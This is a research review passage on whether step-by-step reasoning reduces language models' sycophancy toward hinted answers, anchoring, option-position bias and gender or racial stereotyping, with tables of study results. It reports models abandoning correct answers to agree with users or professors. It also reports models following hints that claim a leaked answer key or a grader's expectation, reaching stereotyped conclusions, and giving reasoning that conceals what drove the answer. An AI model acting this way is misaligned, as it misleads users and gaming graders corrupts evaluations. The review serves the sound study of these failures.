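Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning, which the earlier work had not done. They gave six models about 3,000 questions with right answers, on mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The hint was either a user's remark ("I think the answer is...") or a Stanford professor's suggestion that an option was possibly true. They prompted the models either to give only the answer or to think step by step first.

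The table shows how often each model gave the hinted wrong answer when it answered directly and when it reasoned. It separates questions by whether the model answered them correctly without a hint.

| Model | User's hint, originally right | User's hint, originally wrong | Professor's hint, originally right | Professor's hint, originally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% → 17% | 25% → 45% | 16% → 25% | 37% → 57% |
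| Gemma 2 9B | 22% → 14% | 43% → 25% | 50% → 23% | 56% → 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 24% | 61% → 27% | 77% → 44% | 84% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% → 25% | 73% → 35% | 51% → 18% | 64% → 22% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 1% | 13% → 7% | 22% → 12% | 35% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% → 8% | 54% → 20% | 84% → 21% | 91% → 41% |

In every column, reasoning helped five models and made Claude worse. Qwen improved the most, from 84% to 21%, on questions it had answered correctly before a professor's hint was added. Solving more problems can't fully explain that improvement, because Qwen had already answered those questions correctly without reasoning, though a few of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

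o3-mini is a reasoning model, so its figures probably show the effect of adding visible steps to its thinking, rather than the difference between reasoning and answering directly.

Reasoning moved answers in both directions. Across the six models, it moved 923 answers away from the user's hint and 444 towards it. With the professor's hint, it moved 1,610 away and 347 towards. Claude accounts for 159 of the 444 answers that moved towards the user's hint and 194 of the 347 that moved towards the professor's. Even if reasoning usually helps, a user of any of these models could encounter a question where it creates the bias.

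Feng and colleagues always hinted at an option the model had not originally chosen, and their stated baseline is the direct answer without a hint. A model that reasons might sometimes reach the hinted option without being influenced by the hint, so the second figure in each pair may be slightly too high. This would exaggerate Claude's increase but probably can't explain it. If reasoning often changed Claude's answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, many of them would have moved to a third option, and only about 4% did.

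Third options matter more for other models. With a user's hint, Llama picked one 4% of the time when it answered directly and 31% when it reasoned. Gemma went from 6% to 26%. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of independent thinking, because the model accepts neither the hint nor its first answer. But a third option can also be wrong, and some answers may have changed only because reasoning gives a different result from a direct guess, so a drop in agreement with the hint doesn't mean an equal gain in accuracy. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy less when the prompt contained a hint.

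Some of the benefit may also come from the instruction rather than the reasoning. Feng and colleagues estimated which answer the internal values of the three open-weight models favoured before the models had written anything. Those values already favoured the hinted answer less when the prompt asked for reasoning steps.

The text of the reasoning rarely showed why reasoning had helped. When reasoning corrected an answer, the text usually did not mention the hint. When a model followed the hint on a factual question, the most common fault was that the text supported another answer, or none, and the conclusion then abruptly switched to the hinted option. This suggests that the hint often acts directly on the final choice.

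### Sure and unsure answers

The models in the table followed the hint more often on questions they had originally got wrong, except for GPT-3.5 when it reasoned with a professor's hint. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to lower confidence. They also conclude that reasoning protects right answers more than wrong ones, but their figures don't clearly support that. With a user's hint, the rate of following it fell by more percentage points on the questions originally got wrong for all five models that improved. GPT-3.5's rate fell by 35 points on those questions and by 8 on the ones it had got right.

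*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Models could resist the number when they were confident but wrong, and could still be swayed by it when they were accurate but unsure. Reasoning that makes a model more confident might therefore make its answer harder to shift, whether or not the answer is right.

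*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that pressure had several times more effect on questions a model could easily answer either way. But in the models that changed their answers most, about half of the changes came on questions they had answered with certainty. Reasoning that only settles questions the model is unsure about would not prevent those changes.

### Questions without a right answer

Some questions, such as whether to report a colleague, involve no calculation that could contradict a hint. Feng and colleagues also asked about 3,000 questions of this kind, on everyday moral dilemmas, the quality of an argument and social attitudes. They report that reasoning generally reduced agreement with the hint, but their published counts show several exceptions. The percentages below come from those counts, which leave out some answers, such as those that moved to a third option.

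| Model | User's view, direct → reasoning | Professor's view, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% → 22% | 41% → 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% → 21% | 64% → 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 46% | 89% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% → 38% | 65% → 31% |
| o3-mini | 27% → 13% | 82% → 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% → 20% | 92% → 46% |

When a user gave an opinion, reasoning made three models agree with it more often, made two agree less often, and barely affected Llama. This fits the idea that a model can find an argument for either side when nothing settles the question. The usual fault in the open-weight models' reasoning was one-sidedness, such as listing only the advantages of the hinted choice.

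The results for the professor's view fit that idea less well. Reasoning cut agreement sharply in four models, even though these questions have no right answer for it to find. One possible reason is that agreement was extremely high without reasoning. A model that must reply with one letter has little to go on except the professor's view, while a model that writes out the considerations can use those too.

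### Irrelevant numbers

Kraishan tested whether thinking reduces anchoring and five other biases known from research on people. Each of 30 business scenarios had a plain version and a version with a biasing detail, such as an irrelevant number, and the model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score was:

score = direction × (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

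The direction is +1 or −1, so a positive score always means that answers shifted the way people's answers typically do. Anchoring averaged +0.163, or about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale, and appeared in all seven models.

The cleanest evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, because Kraishan could switch their thinking on and off. Across the six biases, GPT-5.1's average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.243 without thinking and 0.299 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude's result was also inconclusive. More thinking did not reliably reduce anchoring or any other bias.

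The models reasoned only briefly, however. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens per answer, whatever limit Kraishan requested, and Claude averaged between 437 and 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000, but Kraishan couldn't turn off their reasoning and had to compare them with related models. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning don't eliminate anchoring, but weaker evidence about long reasoning. It also used only five scenarios for each bias, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

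Four of the other biases, including framing, went in the opposite direction from the human pattern in every model, but only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. In Claude and GPT-5.1, the average score over all six biases moved slightly further from the human direction as thinking increased. A test that measured only human-like errors could count this as an improvement, even though the irrelevant detail was still changing the answer.

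*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found more benefit from reasoning, which reduced anchoring the most of the remedies tested, though none eliminated it. Part of the evidence is that reasoning models were less affected than others, which may reflect their training. The questions may also matter, because Kraishan's scenarios ask for a judgement, and a model can deliberate about one at length without producing a figure that contradicts the anchor.

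### Code instead of prose

A hint might sway a model less when it reasons in code than in prose, because a program runs the calculation and the hint can't change the output. An experiment tested this with GPT-4o on 500 multiple-choice mathematics problems. The model either reasoned in words or wrote and ran Python code, with and without a user's suggestion of a wrong answer.

| | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, hint | Loss |
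|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 88.2% | 83.0% | 5.2 points |
| Python code | 95.8% | 90.7% | 5.1 points |

Using code made GPT-4o more accurate but did not change how much accuracy it lost because of the hint. Both conditions involved reasoning, so the experiment does not show how the hint affects direct answers. It also did not measure how often the model chose the suggested option.

The bias can persist even when the calculation is correct. In one problem, four students were drawn at random from a class of 28, and the task was to find the chance that they included at least two of the top three in geography. The code correctly gave about 0.0452 (37/819), but GPT-4o then equated this with the suggested answer, 51/3448, which is about 0.015. Less often, the code itself was wrong. In a problem about lamps, it treated two dependent events as independent and produced the suggested 1/2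 instead of 7/20.

The loss of 5 points is far smaller than the 36 points that Turpin and colleagues found, but newer models explain at most part of the difference. GPT-3.5, which they tested, also lost only 5 points on these mathematics problems, going from 55% to 50%. So the choice of questions can change the apparent strength of a hint as much as the choice of model.

### How often reasoning models follow a hint

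Reasoning models still switch to hinted answers fairly often. Chua and Evans found that their hints made reasoning models switch about 10% to 30% of the time, well above the 1% to 5% expected from chance, though some models resisted particular hints. Chua and Evans used a professor's opinion because current models were less influenced by a user's opinion.

In *Lie to Me*, the average switch rate over six hints ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The number of switched answers for each hint implies these rates across all the models:

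| Hint | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorization | 54% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 47% |
| An expert professor believes this option is right | 34% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer key | 26% |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 11% |
| The hinted option is in position A | 3% |

(The paper's own ranking puts the professor above the grader, but its counts show the reverse.)

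A model's accuracy did not reliably predict how often it followed hints. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 answered almost the same share of questions without hints correctly, 86.9% and 86.8%, but R1 followed hints 41.2% of the time, twice as often as MiniMax-M2.5. The least accurate model, OLMo-3-7B, followed them only 26.3% of the time.

The two strongest hints claim to reveal the recorded answer. If a model treats the claim as true, following the hint is a sensible way to answer correctly, and further reasoning may only confirm that choice. Reasoning can expose a weak argument more easily than a false claim about the recorded answer.

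Neither study had the same models answer without reasoning first, so we can't tell from the rates whether reasoning made the hints less influential. However, considerable bias remained even with built-in reasoning.

### Telling the model to ignore the hint

Several hints in Chua and colleagues' tests kept a strong effect even when the prompt warned about them. The prompt with a mislabelled example included an instruction to ignore any incorrect labels, and the effect on GPT-3.5 was 36 points. The prompt with a wrong answer in the model's own turn included an instruction not to be biased by that answer, and the effect was 33 points. In the prompt with the wrong argument, the user said only that they didn't know whether it was correct, and the effect was 67 points. Chua and colleagues did not report results without these warnings, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

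Kraishan also tested a different instruction, which told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring scenarios. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the original effect, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan contrasts this with extra thinking, which did not help. The difference is too small, and the scenarios too few, to establish that restating the numbers works better than extra thinking.

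Telling a model to ignore what users say can also backfire, because users are sometimes right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between giving up a right answer when a user objects without offering new information and correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. An instruction that makes all changes rarer would reduce both. Researchers testing such an instruction therefore need to include some correct, well-supported hints.

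### Removing the hint or training against it

Removing the hint is more reliable than arguing against it, since text that isn't in the prompt can't influence the answer. For the train question, an application could delete the sentence about the professor and send only the times and the options. Chua and colleagues cite a method by Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) that filters irrelevant information out of a prompt before the model answers. Recognizing what to remove is the hard part. A program could easily find "I think the answer is B", but it might keep a misleading argument that looks like useful background. Deleting text also can't remove a bias caused by the order of the options, because they must appear in some order.

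Consistency training teaches a model to ignore a suggested answer that stays in the prompt. Chua and colleagues first collected GPT-3.5's reasoning on plain questions. They then added a user's suggestion to each question and trained the model to produce its original reasoning. They chose the suggested option at random, so that it was sometimes right and the model would learn to disregard suggestions instead of always rejecting them. The method needs no answer key because the training target is the model's own reasoning without the suggestion.

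On new sets of questions, the training cut the effect of a suggested answer by 86%, from 23 points to 3. It also cut the effects of the eight hints it had not covered by 37% on average, from 43 points to 27. Some of this reduction would have happened anyway, since in a control model trained on the same kind of material without hints, the effect of the suggested answer fell by 28% and the effects of the other hints fell by 12%.

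The benefit varied a great deal between hints. The bias from "Are you sure?" fell from 50 points to 17, but the bias from the wrong argument only fell from 67 to 59, and the bias from option order hardly changed. Training on many wordings of the suggestion reduced the bias from the other hints by 37% on average, compared with 20% when training used a single wording.

Consistency training on only direct answers still reduced these other biases by 30% when the model reasoned. A hint therefore seems to work in partly the same way with and without reasoning, which may be one reason reasoning by itself doesn't remove the bias.

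After the training, the model's accuracy on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests that it had become slightly too ready to disregard what users wrote. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that the method also made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, less sycophantic. A version that trained the model's internal activations to stay the same with and without the hint reduced sycophancy equally well.

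## Does free reasoning reduce biases that nobody injected?

Free reasoning reduces some of these biases and makes others worse. It tends to help when the question contains information that supports one answer, such as a document stating the fact the model needs. When two options are about equally good, or the model has to predict how a person will behave, reasoning often doesn't reduce the bias and sometimes increases it.

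### No unbiased version of the prompt

Researchers can remove an injected bias from the prompt and see what the model answers without it. Other biases come from the model's training or from the layout of the question. For example, a model may favour the first option in every version of the prompt, or associate engineering with men whenever a question mentions an engineer. The bias effect compares answers with and without a hint, so it can't measure these biases.

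Researchers compare two prompts that should get the same answer. They swap the order of the answer options, or change only a person's sex or race, and check whether the model's answer stays the same. If the answer changes, something irrelevant has influenced it. Another method uses questions with a known right answer and a wrong answer that fits a stereotype.

### Which option comes first

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between two investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models saw each pair in both orders.

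Let c be how strongly a model prefers the portfolio that starts in first place, and α the pull of first place itself. The log-odds of choosing the first option (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other option's probability) are then:

original order: c + α

swapped order: −c + α

The average of the two is α, the position bias. It is positive if the model favours the first option and negative if it favours the second. The first option was always labelled A, so α could reflect a preference for first place, for the letter, or for both.

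In the main experiment, the models replied with one letter. Buchanan and Foster then told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The last column below, calculated from α, gives the chance that a model with no preference between the portfolios picks the first option.

| Model | α, direct answer | α, reasoning first | Chance of picking the first of two equal options |
|---|---|---|---|
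| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 54% → 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 59% → 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 67% → 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 58% → 24% |

Some of the increase could come from models being more decisive after writing an argument, which would strengthen every influence on the choice. Buchanan and Foster also estimated κ, which measures how strongly the portfolios' returns and risks affect the log-odds. κ rose in all four models, but the position bias grew faster. The ratio of α to κ rose from 4.5 to 14.4 for Llama and from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma.

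Qwen's change of direction is less certain, because its α was already about −1 with direct answers when Buchanan and Foster drew the pairs of portfolios at random. They suggest reasoning may justify the position bias or make the choice depend on how the text happens to begin. This would resemble the confirmation bias that Wan and colleagues found.

Swapping the options is a more reliable remedy. An application can recover c by asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds, which cancels α. A user who sees only letters can ask in both orders and treat a switch to the other portfolio as a sign that the model has no clear preference. Training can also help. After Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples that included swapped pairs, its α was −0.004 when it answered directly on new pairs of the same kind.

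Models also show position bias when they write multiple-choice questions, because they tend to put the right answer in certain places. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found slightly less of this bias in reasoning versions of some models, such as Qwen's 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's reasoning model still had a strong bias when it wrote questions about a passage.

### Answers that are likely before the question

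A model can also favour an answer because it was common in the training data. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* found that such biases predicted which answers models preferred on MMLU questions and resembled human test-taking strategies, even when the models wrote a chain of thought.

The paper found that combining counterfactual prompting with an ordinary chain of thought did not reduce the bias enough. Its alternative, APriCoT ("Counterfactual Prompting with Agnostically Primed CoT"), is meant to start the reasoning without favouring any option. APriCoT reduced the influence of each answer's initial probability and raised accuracy. Both methods included a chain of thought, so the difference must come from how the prompt set up the reasoning.

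### Stereotypes in questions about people

In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) describe a long disagreement about how reasoning affects social bias. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) found that asking models to think step by step led to more harmful and stereotyped answers to socially sensitive questions. Moore and colleagues (2024) found that chain of thought alone did not reduce differences between groups and could reinforce them. But Kabra and colleagues (2025) found less stereotyping in reasoning models on standard tests.

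Many of these studies use BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about age, religion, race and other characteristics. The options for each question are two people from different groups and an answer such as "Not enough info". That last option is right when the question is ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't show which person is the answer. A clear question gives enough information to choose one of the people.

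Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, show how reasoning can go wrong on an ambiguous question. In the scenario, a Muslim person and a Mormon person both ran from a crime scene shortly before a bomb exploded, and the model has to answer who probably planted it. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first noted that nobody's motives were known, but then brought up a stereotype about Muslims and terrorism and blamed the Muslim person.

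Wu and colleagues compared this model and a larger one based on Qwen with ordinary versions of Llama and Qwen. They took the figures for OpenAI's models from an OpenAI report. The table's last column is calculated from their accuracy and bias scores, on the assumption that every wrong answer to an ambiguous question chose one of the two people.

| Model | Clear questions right | Ambiguous questions right | Ambiguous questions given the stereotyped answer |
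|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 79% | 82% | 8% |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's reasoning | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, ordinary | 93% | 93% | 5% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's reasoning | 97% | 95% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 72% | 97% | 3% |
| o1, reasoning | 93% | 96% | 4% |
| o1-mini, reasoning | 94% | 88% | 11% |
| o3-mini, reasoning | 96% | 82% | 16% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more accurate but no less biased, and often more biased. Their bias score for ambiguous questions is based only on answers that picked a person. It is the share of those answers that went against the stereotype, so a higher score is better. Llama's score fell from 0.56 to 0.51 after reasoning training, which supports their conclusion. But the reasoning version also picked a person less often, so it gave fewer stereotyped answers overall.

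Qwen's score rose from 0.34 to 0.51, an improvement by this definition. But the lower figure may be wrong, because the ordinary Qwen model scored exactly zero in five of the eleven categories, including race, where the other four open-weight models all scored at least 0.96.

OpenAI's small reasoning models gave many more stereotyped answers than GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have chosen "Not enough info" too readily, which would explain why it did so well on ambiguous questions and so badly on clear ones. The models also differ in training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning.

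### Biased reasoning and biased answers

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each reasoning step for bias to find out whether stereotypes in the reasoning cause wrong answers. On questions about age, the steps were more heavily stereotyped when the answer was wrong. Some right answers also contained one or two biased steps, which the model being tested sometimes recognized and rejected.

They then gave the reasoning to the ordinary models, with and without the biased steps. Removing those steps raised accuracy in all four groups of questions, by 51 points in one. A gain that large is not surprising, because all the reasoning came from questions that the reasoning model had answered wrongly. Some of the deleted steps may have stated the wrong answer, which the ordinary models could have copied if those steps were left in.

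In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how closely bias in a model's reasoning matched bias in its answer. They tested five small models on BBQ and used a larger Llama model to judge whether each chain of thought was biased. The correlation was below 0.6 for every model and every type of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. They conclude that a model can give a biased answer without biased reasoning.

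The way they measured bias weakens that conclusion. They counted every wrong answer as biased, including "Not enough info" when the text clearly identified the person. Such a mistake may involve no stereotype, so it would lower the correlation even if stereotyped reasoning always led to stereotyped answers. The judge's errors would lower it too.

Asking for a chain of thought made some of the five models fairer and others less fair, on a score that again counted right answers. When Rajwal and colleagues put unbiased reasoning into the prompt, results generally improved, and biased reasoning made them worse. A model's own reasoning helped more than another model's. So the content of a chain of thought can affect a model's fairness, but an instruction to reason doesn't control that content.

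*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) looks for gender bias inside a language model while the model reasons. It monitors attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words affect the next one, and uses probes. It combines these measurements with a classification of the ways reasoning fails. The paper cites earlier work that found biased attention mostly in the middle and later layers, with strong stereotyping in only a small share of the heads. A chain of thought could therefore contain no stereotype while these heads still influence the answer.

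### Changing only sex or race

Pan and colleagues isolated the effect of thinking by testing three open-weight reasoning models with it off and on. They gave the models short descriptions of real people from three sets of records and asked them to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, would commit another crime within two years, or would fail to make a credit-card payment the next month. Each description came in two versions that differed only in the person's sex or, for the crime records, race. A "flip" is a pair whose versions got different predictions. The table shows the share of flips with thinking off and on, calculated from the published counts.

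| Model | Income (sex) | Crime (race) | Credit (sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% → 7.9% | 2.9% → 6.9% | 0.5% → 2.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 3.2% → 9.0% | 0.3% → 7.0% | 2.5% → 12.0% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's reasoning | 2.0% → 13.3% | 0.3% → 12.5% | 0.2% → 9.7% |

Thinking increased flips in all nine cases. Across 41,404 pairs, it removed 620 of the 688 flips that occurred without it but created 3,508 new ones. The R1-trained model's result for crime is less certain, because without thinking the model refused to answer most of the crime questions, leaving only 1,430 pairs.

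The models also assigned high probability to their answers in the new flips. In those pairs, the average difference between the two versions in the probability of a "yes" was 0.024 without thinking and 0.835 with it. To track this difference, Pan and colleagues cut each chain of thought into ten equal parts and made the model answer after each one. The difference grew as the thinking went on. Usually the model kept its initial prediction for one version and drifted towards the opposite answer for the other.

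Despite these flips, the gap between the groups' average predictions never changed by more than 3.5 points. It grew in four cases, shrank in four and hardly changed in one. Many of the flips must therefore have cancelled out, so they don't necessarily mean that the models became more prejudiced against one group. That would have pushed most flips in the same direction and widened the gap.

Some flips may occur because even trivial changes to the prompt can alter the model's answer. Pan and colleagues always used the most probable token, which rules out random sampling but not this sensitivity. A control that changed an irrelevant detail, such as the order of two facts, would show how many flips are specific to sex and race. Some probably are, since the reasoning in one of their examples is openly gender-biased. Either way, the person's outcome changed with their sex or race.

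The gap between groups can also be large. Pan and colleagues cite a hiring test by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which a reasoning model's interview rates differed by 10% to 12% between groups, and its chain of thought did not reveal the bias.

### Is longer reasoning less biased?

Reasoning length is a poor guide to how biased an answer is. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that a small Llama model trained on R1's reasoning tended to write more before wrong answers. On BBQ, the correlation between length and correctness was −0.16 for ambiguous questions and −0.23 for clear ones, so length accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the variation in correctness.

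How the model uses the extra text may matter more. *BiasTrace* (2026) labelled some Qwen3 reasoning as "overthinking", meaning excessive deliberation. After controlling for length, reasoning with this label had about 2.5 times the odds of leading to a biased answer. Longer reasoning also predicted more bias.

*Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values affect their numerical estimates, found the opposite pattern in most of its models, though not in Qwen's. Claude Opus 4.7's estimates were less biased after longer reasoning on eight of nine questions. According to the paper, the longer reasoning may not have caused this. Each question had a threshold, and the model's values disfavoured estimates on one side of it, the "bad" side. Models tended to reason for longer and make more estimates when their first estimate fell on the bad side. Reasoning that started there also ended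 with less bias, possibly because of the starting point.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) similarly found that models wrote at least 21% more on questions where their direct answers deviated further. Bias can therefore affect the length of the reasoning, and length may also make the answer better or worse. To find out what length does, researchers need to vary it themselves, for example by changing the effort setting or cutting the thinking short.

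### Information that can overrule the bias

As with hints, reasoning works best when it can produce a result that contradicts the biased answer. *The First Impression Problem* asked models to count characters in Chinese text. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 55.8% when it answered directly to 99.2% after reasoning, and QwQ-32B's rose from 36.8% to 92.6%. A model can correct a bad guess by going through the text one character at a time, and its preference for a particular answer has little effect on that count.

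Similarly, when models look for an answer in a set of documents, they often use a document more or less well depending on where it appears in the prompt. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models performed more evenly across positions than other models, in tests with DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. Reasoning lets a model compare the documents before it answers, and one of them may settle the question, whereas comparing two equally good portfolios gives it no reason to prefer either.

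Buchanan and Foster also gave seven models three kinds of portfolio pairs, each pair in both orders, and counted how often position alone decided the choice.

| Pair of portfolios | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One is better on both return and risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
| Both have about the same value to the model | 42% |

Position bias never led one strongly biased model to choose a clearly worse portfolio, but it decided many of the model's choices when the portfolios were about equal. The model answered directly, so these results don't show how reasoning affects either kind of pair. But they suggest that the large position biases seen after reasoning would change few decisions when one option is clearly better.

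On BBQ, reasoning models usually did better than ordinary ones on clear questions, where they could use the facts in the text. Ambiguous questions also have a right answer, but a model reaches it by identifying that a fact is missing and then stopping. Further reasoning gives it more chances to fill that gap with a stereotype, as in the bomb question. The two models trained on R1's reasoning still did better than their ordinary versions on ambiguous questions, so this risk doesn't always outweigh the benefit of reading more carefully.

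The records in Pan and colleagues' tests include relevant facts, such as a person's job or payment history, but these can't establish whether that person will miss a payment. A model can describe the same facts as reassuring in one version and worrying in the other without making an obvious mistake in either.

This explanation fits most of the results, but the studies differ in their models, tasks and measures of bias. A better test would keep the model and the bias the same and change only how much the question reveals. Buchanan and Foster's three kinds of pairs would suit this test well if the same models chose from each pair both with and without reasoning.
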